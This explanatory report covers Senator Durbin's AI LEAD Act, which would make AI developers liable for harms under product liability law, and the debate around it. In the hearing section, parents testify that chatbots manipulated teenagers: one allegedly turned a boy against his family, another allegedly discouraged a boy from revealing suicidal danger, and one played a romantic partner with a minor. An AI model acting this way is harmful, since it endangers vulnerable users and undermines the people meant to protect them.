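# Dick Durbin's case for making AI companies liable for their products, and the response to it

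## Why Durbin turned to lawsuits, up to September 2025

Dick Durbin is a Democratic senator from Illinois, a former trial lawyer and a long-time opponent of the tobacco industry. He chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee from 2021 until Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025, and then became its ranking Democrat. In September 2025 he and Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue AI companies in federal court when an AI system injures them. Durbin argues that companies build safer products once injuries cost them money. He presents lawsuits as the quickest remedy and has also supported regulation.

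### What product liability covers

A tort is a civil wrong for which the injured person can sue for compensation. Product liability is the part of tort law that holds those who make or sell a product liable for injuries its defects cause. Some defects affect a single item, such as a bottle that left the factory cracked. A design defect affects every item, and the injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have been safer. A company can also be sued for failure to warn if it left out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Because every user of a chatbot gets much the same software, lawsuits over chatbots are mostly about design and warnings.

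The injured person can argue negligence, meaning that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product pays even if it took all possible care. The two differ less than they seem to in design cases, because asking whether a safer design was reasonable is close to asking whether the company was careful.

A Texas mother made most of these claims together in December 2024, when she sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, along with its founders and Google. She attached the complaint to her statement to the Senate, *Testimony of A.F* (A.F., 2025). Her lawyers claimed strict liability for defective design, arguing that a chatbot much less harmful to minors was feasible at little or no extra cost. They also claimed negligence, and strict liability for failure to warn, arguing that only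 the defendants knew the dangers.

The strict liability claims depend on AI being a product, but AI companies have argued that they supply a service. Someone who sues over a service, such as bad legal advice, ordinarily has to prove negligence instead. Software fits neither category well. It is intangible, the company often runs it on its own computers and keeps changing it, and a chatbot delivers mostly words, which also allows a free-speech defense under the First Amendment. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, rejected the service argument at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025). He compared AI to a toaster or a car, "except it's intangible", and a harmful chatbot to a car with bad brakes.

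The law was less settled than his comparison suggests. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, collected public comments on AI accountability in 2023. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) cites one commenter who described legal experts as divided on how AI harms fit into product liability and related areas of law. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a similar suit against Character.AI go ahead. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, says in its *Litigation Case Study* that her ruling shows AI can count as a product. But it was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts were free to disagree.

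### Section 230 and the lesson Durbin drew from it

Durbin had long argued about social media before he turned to AI. Section 230, passed in 1996, shields online services from most liability for content that other people supply. In March 2023, he told the Senate that the law had to change so that platforms would "have an incentive to protect children", and that platforms that failed to protect them should face civil suits, according to Senator Durbin's office (2023).

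Two months later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. Durbin attended as chairman of the full committee. According to the printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Durbin told Altman that Congress had excused the internet industry from liability in its early years to give it breathing space. He thought child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales were among the results, and said, "I don't want to repeat that mistake again." Altman agreed that companies like his bore a lot of responsibility, but he wanted a new framework that would also place some on users and on the businesses that build on OpenAI's tools.

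In the same exchange, Durbin said he hoped for a new federal agency for AI. His letter to NTIA the following month combined the two approaches. He asked for an "accountability regime" with possible civil liability under federal and state law. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him as saying the regime should include testing before release, continuing audits and transparency rules.

The next day, Durbin raised the idea with Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group. She opposed his bill to let victims of online child abuse material sue platforms. Durbin put it to her that a company releasing a voice-cloning tool can foresee some of the misuse, and should be legally accountable if it leaves out adequate safeguards. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witness During Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*,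 she replied that companies overreact when they fear lawsuits, and that platforms would have a reason to take down lawful posts too. Durbin gave a moral answer, that accountability for what one produces is "as basic as justice in America", but did not address her practical concern.

By 2025 Durbin wanted to repeal Section 230. A release from that year, archived by Capitol Releases, announced that he would join Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, and four other senators in a bill to end it after two years. According to the release, the law's "usefulness has long since passed". The bill was still pending before the Senate Commerce Committee in 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin Questions Witnesses During Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing On Protecting Kids Online*.

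Repealing Section 230 may matter less for chatbots than for social media, because the law protects a service against claims over other people's content and a chatbot composes its own replies. In a December 2023 coalition letter, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, described the disagreement over whether the law covers AI output. Some lawyers would extend the protection to that output. Others, including the lawmakers who wrote Section 230, hold that AI companies help create the output and so are not protected. No court had yet ruled on the question. Durbin's case for AI liability therefore uses Section 230 mainly as a cautionary example.

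### The hearing of September 16, 2025

Durbin announced the AI LEAD Act at a hearing of the Judiciary Committee's crime subcommittee, which Hawley chaired. Three parents testified. A.F., who appeared as Jane Doe, said her teenage son, who has autism, began to harm himself after months on Character.AI. She said its chatbots had turned him against his parents and his church, and that he now lived in a residential treatment center. Megan Garcia's son Sewell Setzer III died by suicide at 14 after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot that played a romantic partner. Matthew Raine's son Adam died by suicide at 16. Raine testified that ChatGPT had discouraged Adam from letting his family see that he was in danger, and had mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had.

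All three families had sued. Character.AI and Google settled a first group of cases on confidential terms in January 2026 (Levine, 2026, *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*).

Describing her lawsuit, Doe said Character.AI had forced the family into arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a public trial. She said it had relied on a contract that her son supposedly accepted at 15 and that capped the company's liability at $100, the hearing's most repeated number. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered you 100 bucks", and she said yes.

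A Character.AI spokesperson told Ars Technica that the company had neither offered Doe $100 nor asserted that its liability in her case was limited to that amount (*After child’s trauma, chatbot maker allegedly forced mom to arbitration*). The company's terms do contain such a limit. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, reproduces the clause, which caps the company's total liability to a user at $100 or what the user has paid, whichever is greater. In March 2025 the families were already arguing that the arbitration clause in the same terms did not bind children, according to MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025).

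Durbin called the arbitration "hideous" and the sum outrageous. In his opening statement, he had said that giving victims a day in court was "the quickest way to solve the problem", adding, as a former trial lawyer, that it "gets their attention in a hurry". After the parents had spoken, he said that "if you put a price on this conduct, it'll change."

The witnesses wanted more than lawsuits. Doe asked for safety testing and outside certification before release, and Garcia asked for age checks to keep minors off chatbots.

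### The incentive argument

Durbin has not set out his argument formally, but his remarks amount to the following reasoning. An AI company gains by releasing a product early, but when the product injures someone, that person and their family bear the cost. A successful lawsuit shifts that cost to the company. A company that expects such lawsuits will pay for safety in advance, as long as it costs less than the damages it avoids.

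The parents supplied the evidence for the first step. Raine, who was suing OpenAI, testified that the company had squeezed months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model his son used, into one week to beat competitors. Garcia, who was suing Character.AI, said that Noam Shazeer, one of its founders, had spoken publicly of wanting to launch as fast as he could. Durbin pointed to the $2.7 billion that Google had paid in the deal that brought Shazeer back.

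Suppose a safeguard costs a company $5 million a year and prevents four injuries a year, each of which does $3 million of harm. The company compares the cost of the safeguard with the damages it would otherwise pay.

| Legal position | Damages avoided per year | Does the company buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract caps liability at $100 per person | $400 | No |
| Every victim recovers in full | $12 million | Yes |
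| One victim in four recovers in full | $3 million | No |

The safeguard is worth having in every row, since it costs $5 million and prevents $12 million of harm. The company buys it only if more than about 42 percent of victims recover their losses. If only one in four does, a court would have to award that person more than $5 million for a $3 million injury before the company would buy the safeguard. Lawyers' fees and bad publicity would add to the company's losses from going without it, while insurance could reduce them.

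Durbin's argument therefore depends on how many injured people can win in court. They first have to know that an AI system harmed them, and NTIA warned that proof of this, "or even recognition", can be hard to get. The parents at the hearing had unusually good evidence, because they had found the conversations on their sons' phones. Even so, Garcia said that Character Technologies had withheld her son's last messages as trade secrets, though the company told Ars Technica that it had never denied her access to his chats. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may never learn that software was involved.

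The claim must also survive the terms of the contract and the defense that AI is a service rather than a product, and the company must be able to pay. A small developer can ignore a judgment larger than everything it owns, and the damages from a disaster could exceed what even a large developer is worth.

Liability can make a product safer only if the company has an effective way to prevent the harm. Raine had a good reply to the complaint that chatbots are too hard to control. He said ChatGPT already shut down some politically sensitive conversations, so OpenAI could have made it do the same for conversations about suicide. Damages also have to be fairly close to the harm done. If they are much higher, companies may withdraw useful features along with dangerous ones. Reeve Givens had raised the same worry about lawful posts.

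Lawsuits may not be quick. Doe had sued nine months before the hearing and was still fighting over where her case belonged. The best defense of Durbin's word "quickest" is that companies respond to the prospect of a lawsuit, long before any verdict. Domnick, a trial lawyer, told the Senate in a statement that the right to sue pushes companies toward safe design even if nobody has yet used it. Trial lawyers have an interest in that view, and the chatbot cases count somewhat against it, because state product liability law already existed when these companies released their chatbots. A supporter of the bill can answer that the right was too uncertain to deter companies, given the doubts about software and the clauses in the contracts. That answer is plausible, and it makes the case for a new law depend on removing those doubts.

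### The tobacco comparison

Durbin cited tobacco as evidence that an industry can be made to change. He told the hearing that 25 percent of grade-school children used tobacco products when he began fighting the cigarette companies, and that the figure was now under 5 percent, though he granted that vaping remained a problem. The only measure he named was the ban on smoking aboard aircraft, and he did not mention lawsuits.

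His record in the 1990s also includes several ways of making companies pay for their conduct. In 1997 he and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, won a 95 to 3 vote to repeal a $50 billion credit that would have let cigarette companies pay less under any national tobacco settlement, as Novelli (1997) explained in *Statement* for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. In June 1998, the Congressional Record shows, the Senate was debating a Durbin amendment on underage tobacco use alongside separate proposals on the manufacturers' civil liability. The bill would have raised cigarette prices by an estimated $1.10 a pack over five years and fined manufacturers up to $7 billion a year if youth smoking did not fall, according to the Congressional Research Service. Neither measure depended on a lawsuit. The bill died when its supporters fell three votes short of ending debate, as California Healthline's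 *TOBACCO* reported.

Lawsuits did play a part. In November 1998 the largest cigarette companies settled suits by most of the states, accepting yearly payments and limits on marketing to the young, and they raised prices to cover the cost. But federal and state governments also raised tobacco taxes and banned smoking in many public places, and in 2019 Congress raised the minimum age for buying tobacco to 21. These measures overlapped for years, and some of them worked by raising the price of a pack, so Durbin's two percentages cannot show how much of the fall each one caused. The history also casts doubt on the word "quickest", because smokers began suing in the 1950s and won almost nothing for four decades. Tobacco supports the claim that higher costs and firm rules together can change an industry, which fits Durbin's wider record better than the case for lawsuits alone.

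Durbin introduced the AI LEAD Act on September 29, 2025 without a speech, asking only that the Senate print the text (Congressional Record, 2025). His argument appears in the bill's findings, which describe AI systems as products and product liability as a way of "incentivizing safety". In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, he said more bluntly that tech companies had designed chatbots to protect their profits, and that the prospect of being sued would force them to design for safety.

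## The AI LEAD Act and how a lawsuit under it would work

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley announced the bill on September 30, 2025, the day after its introduction. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's release, Durbin told AI companies to "keep innovating, but do it responsibly". Hawley compared AI to a defective toy car in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2025). He said parents can sue the maker if the car breaks and injures their child, and he saw no reason to treat AI differently.

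The sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, adds that the bill does not prescribe steps that developers must take. That is accurate, with small exceptions. The bill requires no testing or license and creates no agency. Developers would choose their own precautions, but they would learn whether those were enough only after an injury, when judges and juries would decide whether a company should have built its system differently.

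### What the bill covers

The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) classifies every AI system as a product, which would remove the defense that a chatbot is a service. It defines an AI system as any software or data tool that can make or assist predictions, recommendations, actions or decisions using machine learning, statistical models or any other computational method. The bill's official purpose refers to "advanced" AI, but the definition doesn't require a system to be advanced. It covers chatbots and, read literally, would also cover a spreadsheet that forecasts sales.

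The definition of "design" is also wide. It includes the choice of training data, along with training, testing, auditing and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model to a particular job). It also includes "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system. Large models acquire abilities that nobody programmed, and a developer might otherwise argue that such an ability was accidental and so not part of the design. A victim who sues over a design still has to show that the risk was foreseeable, so the developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

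*Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a commentary from the law firm Leake & Andersson, traces the bill in part to a model statute from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative group that drafts bills for state legislators. ALEC's *Product Liability Act* defines design in nearly the same words as the bill, except that it omits training data and unexpected behaviors. But ALEC's model keeps liability narrow by excluding commercial losses and allowing no claim for emotional harm unless the victim was also physically injured.

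Durbin and Hawley kept neither limit. Their definition of harm covers death, physical injury, property damage, financial or reputational injury, mental anguish and emotional distress. It also covers any "distortion of a person's behavior" that a reasonable person would find highly offensive. A job applicant whom a screening program wrongly rejects could sue over lost income. Someone whom a chatbot falsely describes as a criminal could also sue.

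Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith, asked in a December 2025 post on the Drug and Device Law Blog what behavioral distortion is and how anyone would prove it. Her firm defends companies in product liability cases, so she was writing from the likely defendants' side. Her question is still fair, because the bill does not define the phrase, and advertisements and games change people's behavior too.

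### Four routes to developer liability

The victim has to prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, which means showing that it is more likely true than not. Any one of four claims is enough:

- The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design, and this caused the harm.
- The developer failed to take reasonable care over instructions or warnings, and this caused the harm.
- The developer made a specific promise about the product (an express warranty), the product did not live up to it, and this caused the harm.
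- The product was in a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition when the developer sold or distributed it, and this caused the harm. This is the strict liability claim.

The strict liability wording is about sixty years old and comes from section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. Cantu reprints the section in *Reflections on Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts*. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, writes the Restatements to summarize American law, and many state courts follow them.

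For negligent design, the bill takes the reasonable alternative design test from the institute's next version, the Restatement (Third). The victim must also show that leaving out the alternative made the product not reasonably safe. *Alternative Approaches to Alternative Design* (2015) calls the alternative design requirement the most notable and controversial part of that Restatement. Meeting it usually means paying engineers to design a better product than the one the company sold. This may be cheaper in chatbot cases if the company already uses the missing safeguard for other topics, as Raine said of ChatGPT.

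Under the bill, the victim does not have to propose an alternative design if the original was "manifestly unreasonable". Leake & Andersson point out that the bill does not define the term. The Restatement's example is an exploding cigar, which is so dangerous and has so little use that no improved version is worth discussing. A lawyer might say the same of a chatbot built to play a romantic partner for children, but few general-purpose systems would come close to meeting that standard.

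A court may also infer a defect from the circumstances, without proof of exactly what went wrong. The harm must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect, and must not be due entirely to other causes. If a teenager was already depressed, for example, a jury could still infer that a defect contributed to the harm. Lanphear doubts that "ordinarily" means much for a large model, whose output varies with its training data, its safeguards and the user's prompt. She also thinks the rule is looser than the usual state rule, which requires victims to exclude other reasonable causes.

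If a product breaks an applicable safety statute or regulation, the bill treats it as defective with respect to the risk that the rule addresses. A court may consider a product's compliance with such rules, but the developer can still lose. For example, if a law required companion chatbots to interrupt conversations about suicide and one failed to do so, the victim's family would not have to prove separately that the chatbot was defective, but they would still have to prove that the failure caused the harm. State AI safety laws could also count, because the bill does not limit this provision to federal rules.

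Lanphear calls the arrangement biased. Her criticism would apply equally to existing American doctrine, because the bill copies both this rule and the one on inferred defects almost word for word from the Restatement (Third). The imbalance also makes sense, because regulators set minimum standards, often years before an injury, and a developer may know of dangers that the regulators did not consider.

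To win a claim over warnings, the victim must show that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers need not warn of an open and obvious risk, but the bill presumes that no risk is open and obvious to a user under 18. A company could try to rebut that presumption, perhaps with evidence of what a particular 17-year-old knew. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg therefore went further than the bill's text when it advised companies, in the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), that the defense is unavailable against minors.

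### Contracts, plaintiffs and deadlines

Developers and deployers could no longer use their terms and conditions to waive a user's rights, rule out a court or procedure, or unreasonably limit their liability. Courts could not enforce such clauses, almost certainly including the $100 liability cap in Character.AI's terms.

The bill's effect on arbitration clauses is less certain, because it never mentions arbitration. In *CompuCredit v. Greenwood* (2012), the Supreme Court enforced an arbitration clause even though the statute told consumers they had a right to sue and barred waivers of its protections. The AI LEAD Act is more explicit, since it protects the choice of forum, but a company could still cite *CompuCredit* as precedent. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that names arbitration.

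The US attorney general, state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals could sue in federal court. They could ask for damages, an order to stop the harmful conduct, and their lawyers' fees. Recovering those fees matters to the incentive argument because a person with a modest loss can seldom afford to sue a large company. Only the US attorney general could seek civil penalties, and the bill sets no amount for them. Although the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", its list of who may sue does not include businesses.

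A victim has four years to sue, counted from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. For minors, the four years start when they turn 18, so a child injured at 14 could sue until age 22. Foreign developers may not deploy their systems in the United States unless they name an agent there who can accept legal papers. An agent makes it easier to start a lawsuit, but collecting damages from a company with no American assets would still be difficult.

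The bill would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law, if the lawsuit was filed afterward. Barnes & Thornburg thinks this raises due process and fairness problems. Courts usually let Congress impose civil liability for past conduct if it does so plainly, as this bill does. But the clause fits poorly with Durbin's main argument, because the prospect of a lawsuit cannot change a design decision that a company made in 2023. Its purpose is to compensate families who have already been harmed.

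### A worked example

Suppose a 15-year-old talks for months with a companion app, a chatbot that plays a friend or partner, and then seriously injures herself. The app is run by a small company (the app firm), which licenses the language model behind it from a larger company (the model company). Her parents sue both companies on her behalf. They argue that the model should have broken off romantic role-play with a minor and that nobody warned her of the risks. A jury sets the damages at $10 million.

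The model company is a developer, and the app firm is a deployer because it operates the model for others. The lawyers would first argue over whether the app firm is also a developer. The bill counts anyone who designs or codes an AI system as a developer, and the app is arguably an AI system itself. If the court agreed, the app firm would be directly liable for its own design and warnings. The figures below assume the court treats it only as a deployer.

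| What the court finds | Model company pays | App firm pays |
|---|---|---|
| The model company is at fault and solvent, and the app firm used the model as intended | $10 million | Nothing |
| The app firm substantially modified the model, and this alone caused the harm | Nothing | $10 million |
| Both are at fault, the model company for 70 percent and the app firm for 30 percent | $7 million | $3 million |
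| The model company is at fault but insolvent, and the app firm used the model as intended | Nothing to the family | $10 million |

When the model company is in the case and able to pay, the court must dismiss the app firm on request, unless the app firm is liable for its own conduct. As a deployer, the app firm is liable for its own conduct only if it substantially modified the model or intentionally misused it, and carelessness is not enough. An app firm that carelessly failed to check its users' ages could therefore leave the case without paying. The parents' best argument would be that the firm intentionally misused the model, for instance by serving children when the license forbade it.

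The app firm might instead have retrained the model to remove its refusals and to pursue romance with users of any age. It would be liable as though it were a developer if the retraining was a substantial modification, which is a deliberate change that alters the product's purpose, function or design and that the developer neither authorized nor reasonably anticipated. The model company would have a complete defense to strict liability only if the modification was the sole cause of the harm. If it had sold the app firm the tools for fine-tuning, it would also have trouble arguing that it had not anticipated fine-tuning.

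The bill is unclear about how much the family could collect from each company under the 70 to 30 split. Ordinarily, when two defendants are "jointly and severally" liable, the victim can collect everything from either one and leave them to settle up between themselves. The bill makes each company jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which combines that rule with the opposite one, under which each defendant owes only its own share. The $7 million and $3 million in the table follow the second rule, which is the more natural reading. The section-by-section summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee omits the words about portions, which suggests that the sponsors may have meant to let the family collect the full $10 million from either company.

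If the model company is not part of the case because it is insolvent or beyond the court's jurisdiction, the court may hold the app firm liable in its place and make it pay the whole $10 million. The app firm then has a right to indemnity, meaning it can demand the money back from the model company. If the model company is bankrupt and its creditors receive five cents on the dollar, the app firm recovers $500,000 and loses $9.5 million. If the app firm itself has only $2 million, the family collects $2 million at most, because the bill does not require either company to carry insurance.

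The stand-in rule gives an app firm a reason to check that its supplier is careful and well funded, which favors the largest model companies. Read literally, the rule also covers ordinary users, because the bill counts anyone who uses an AI system, even for personal purposes, as a deployer. The sponsors are very unlikely to have intended this. The bill says courts "may" hold a deployer liable in the developer's place, so a judge could refuse to apply the rule to an ordinary user.

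### What the text leaves open

The bill does not mention Section 230. Barnes & Thornburg write that classifying AI systems as products rules out immunity under that law, but the bill's text does not go that far. A company could still argue that a harmful answer consisted of other people's content, such as a passage the chatbot had retrieved from a website. One of the bill's findings also states that the bill works "without implicating expressive speech", but Congress cannot eliminate the free-speech defense with a finding.

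The bill does not cap damages. It does not mention punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish especially bad conduct, so judges would have to decide whether the word "damages" includes them.

The largest gap is in strict liability. The bill ties the alternative design test to the negligence claim and gives no test for a "defective condition". On a literal reading, a family that could not identify a safer design could avoid the requirement by suing under strict liability. A company would reply that the cross-reference is a drafting mistake, and it would have some evidence, because the test applies to products that are "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase that otherwise appears only in the strict liability provisions.

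If the test does not apply, courts would have to look elsewhere for the meaning of "defect". Geistfeld (2026), in *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, discusses section 402A rather than the bill, but the two use the same wording. Under the Restatement (Third), a product malfunctions when it departs from what its maker intended. An airbag is meant to open under certain physical conditions, so a passenger can be injured without any malfunction. Developers usually give an AI safeguard a goal, such as filtering out harmful content, so every failure departs from what they intended. A developer that added a filter would be strictly liable each time the filter missed something, however good the filter was.

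Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures. He would ask whether the product was more dangerous than consumers would expect after an adequate warning that no filter catches everything. His test would protect careful developers from liability, but it suits the chatbot cases poorly. A 14-year-old may have no clear expectations of a companion app, and a developer could lower everyone's expectations with a blunt enough warning.

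### The comparison with European law

Lanphear finds the bill "strikingly reminiscent" of the European Union's new Product Liability Directive and says its sponsors are following the EU's example. That directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), names software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after December 8, 2026. It matters more now than its drafters expected, because the European Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate directive on AI liability in October 2025 after foreseeing no agreement, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026).

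| | AI LEAD Act | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Physical, property, financial, reputational and emotional | Physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, private property and data |
| Meaning of "defect" | Alternative design test for negligence, none for strict liability | Less safety than a person is entitled to expect |
| Breach of a safety rule | Product counts as defective | Court presumes a defect, but the company may rebut this |
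| Risks that nobody could have discovered | No stated defense to strict liability | A defense, unless a member state removes it |
| Free, noncommercial open-source software | Covered | Exempt |
| Time to sue | Four years from discovery, with no final cutoff | Three years from discovery, and generally no more than ten from sale |

The American bill and the directive both treat software as a product and give victims someone else to sue when the maker is out of reach. But the bill takes most of its wording from the Restatements and ALEC, and the results often differ. It covers more kinds of harm and gives developers fewer defenses. The directive does more to help victims prove their case. Under it, a court must presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that the defect or link is likely. American victims would have to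 rely on the inference from circumstances and on pretrial discovery, which already lets them demand a company's internal documents.

The directive also deals better with software that changes after release. A manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its updates or by its failure to supply an update needed for safety. The AI LEAD Act judges a product as it was "at the time of sale or distribution". That suits products that don't change after sale, but a chatbot company may alter its model every few weeks, and Barnes & Thornburg expect it will be hard to identify a defect at the time of sale in systems that learn. A court could treat each update as a new distribution, though the bill doesn't require this.

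Lanphear thought the bill unlikely to pass in its current form. Product liability in the United States has always been mainly state law, and she recalled that a filibuster had killed an attempt to set national rules in the 1980s. But she saw the bill as a sign that the law is moving toward treating AI as a product. Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, Angus King, a Maine independent, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, joined as sponsors in March 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *AI LEAD Act*. As of June 2026, BillTrack50's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) showed no action since the Senate sent the bill to the Judiciary Committee on the day it was introduced.

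## Supporters, critics and the choice between liability and licensing

Twelve organizations endorsed the AI LEAD Act when Durbin and Hawley announced it. Most were child-safety groups, parents' groups, or lawyers who sue technology companies. The Senate Judiciary Committee published statements from eight of them.

### The supporters and their reasons

Adam Billen of Encode AI, an advocacy group founded by students, came closest to Durbin's reasoning. He said Congress had made a "critical mistake" by shielding social media companies under Section 230, and that the same companies were now building advanced AI. Fairplay, which campaigns against marketing to children, also drew on the history of social media, and welcomed a bill that lets both families and law enforcers sue. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation (NCOSE, 2025) pointed to Meta chatbots that had held "romantic or sensual" conversations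 with children. Issue One, a political reform group, said liability would protect national security and democracy as well as children. That claim is ambitious, because nobody can sue under the bill until someone has suffered a definite injury.

The Center for Humane Technology was not among the twelve, but it praised the bill for reasons beyond protecting children. Its *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* lists bad medical, legal and financial advice, automated decisions that cost people money, and business disruptions when AI products fail. Individuals could sue over most of these harms, but businesses could not sue over their own disruptions. The group also wrote that "high-risk" AI systems should count as products, whereas the bill covers all AI systems.

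The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' trial lawyers, said that people hurt by AI must be able to seek justice before a judge and jury. Its members have a direct financial interest in the bill, because they usually earn a share of what their clients win and the bill would let courts order companies to pay the lawyers' fees. Two other endorsers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, represent families who sue technology companies. The Tech Justice Law Project says the bill builds on testimony from its clients. These lawyers would gain from the bill, but they also know firsthand which defenses the companies raise.

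Bria AI, which makes image generators, was the only AI company on the list. Its chief AI strategy officer, Vered Horesh, said the bill's "greatest value lies in moving beyond punishment after the fact", through clear standards for responsible development. The bill contains no such standards, which its sponsors consider an advantage. Standards might emerge from verdicts over several years, or from separate safety laws. A company that wanted to know in advance what counts as responsible development would need a regulator to tell it, so part of what Horesh wanted would require a different bill.

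### The innovation objection

The main technology trade groups (NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the US Chamber of Commerce) have no known public statement on the bill. NetChoice did testify against an Illinois bill on companion chatbots, partly because of a clause preserving product liability claims. The groups may have thought Durbin's bill was too unlikely to pass to be worth opposing.

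Lanphear, the defense lawyer, objected to the bill's findings, which state as fact that teenagers died after a chatbot exploited them. No court had found any chatbot company liable when she wrote in December 2025, and the first group of cases settled in January 2026 without a ruling on liability.

Much of the public criticism came from Reason, a libertarian magazine. In the week of the announcement, Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* complained that developers would have to spend time and money "bubble-wrapping their tools" instead of keeping America ahead in AI. In their summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the sponsors maintained that "innovation and safety are not mutually exclusive."

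Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, from spring 2026, argued that "virtually any product imaginable can be used maliciously" and that people who misuse a tool, whether a gun or an AI system, should answer for it themselves. It added that Hawley would surely balk at making gun manufacturers pay for murders.

The U.S. Senate text of the bill requires the victim to prove carelessness, a broken promise or a defect, and to show that it was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. The article describes the bill more broadly, as making companies liable when someone's use of an AI system "causes harm". The bill also makes anyone who intentionally misuses an AI system liable, as a deployer, for the resulting harm.

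Still, Reason is right that developers would sometimes pay for what other people do. The strict liability claim covers products that are unreasonably dangerous "when used or misused in a reasonably foreseeable manner". Suppose a swindler uses a voice-cloning tool, the example Durbin raised in 2023, to imitate a man's voice and persuade his grandmother to send $20,000. If the tool let anyone clone any voice, she could argue that the fraud was foreseeable and that the developer should have required recorded consent from the voice's owner. If the developer did require consent and the swindler forged it, her negligence claim would be much weaker, but her strict liability claim might survive because the bill does not define a defect.

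Guns are also an odd benchmark. Congress gave gun makers special protection in 2005 by barring most lawsuits over the criminal use of firearms, and few other manufacturers have anything like it. People can still sue a gun maker if a defective pistol goes off by itself.

The comparison fits the chatbot deaths poorly too. The parents of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine objected to what chatbots wrote to their sons, who were not using the chatbots to attack anyone. A company defending such a case would do better to dispute causation. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. The bill does not define proximate cause, so companies could still make that argument.

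Reason's other example came from Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, a group that promotes new technology. Barkley said strict liability would have discouraged the experiments that produced AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. According to the article, AlphaFold cut prediction times from years to hours and the cost of early-stage drug discovery by 30 to 70 percent. Barkley said this happened because researchers could "release and iterate on imperfect models".

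It is hard to identify anyone AlphaFold would have injured. A wrong prediction wastes a laboratory's time, and any drug based on it would go through clinical trials before reaching the public. A drug company might lose money, but businesses could not sue under the bill.

A better example from the same article is R-Super, from Johns Hopkins University, which trains AI models to outline tumors in a minute or two. An unassisted radiologist needs at least half an hour. Suppose a university gives away a model of this kind, and each year it prevents $50 million of harm by catching cancers early and causes $2 million of harm by missing tumors that a radiologist would have seen. The university earns nothing from the patients the model helps, but those it fails could sue. A careful university would owe nothing under negligence, but under strict liability it would owe $2 million a year if courts treated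 each missed tumor as a defect, and it would probably withdraw the model. The bill has no exemption for free software.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School prefers negligence, partly because he thinks it takes better account of benefits that go to people other than the developer. He would still make it easier to sue. If a model behaved in a way that closely resembled a crime, for example, the victim could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness.

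### The dispute among legal scholars

Scholars were arguing about AI liability well before the bill existed. Catherine Sharkey wrote in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that few approaches to AI harms held as much promise as product liability. In mid-2025 the argument shifted to whether Congress should block state AI laws for ten years. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, supported blocking them, and the law professor Gabriel Weil replied to him that June in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025).

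According to Weil, Frazier thought it was too early to rely on tort law because social norms around AI were still forming. He also thought that judges and state governments lacked the expertise to apply liability consistently, and that differing state rules would hurt small developers.

Weil agrees that officials know too little about AI, but he thinks this favors liability, which gives companies a reason to use what they know. He argues that experts disagree about whether advanced AI is a threat to human survival or a manageable technology, so rules written in advance are likely to be far too strict or far too loose. Liability does not require anyone to settle that question first, because companies will pay little if AI turns out to be safe and a lot if it turns out to be dangerous.

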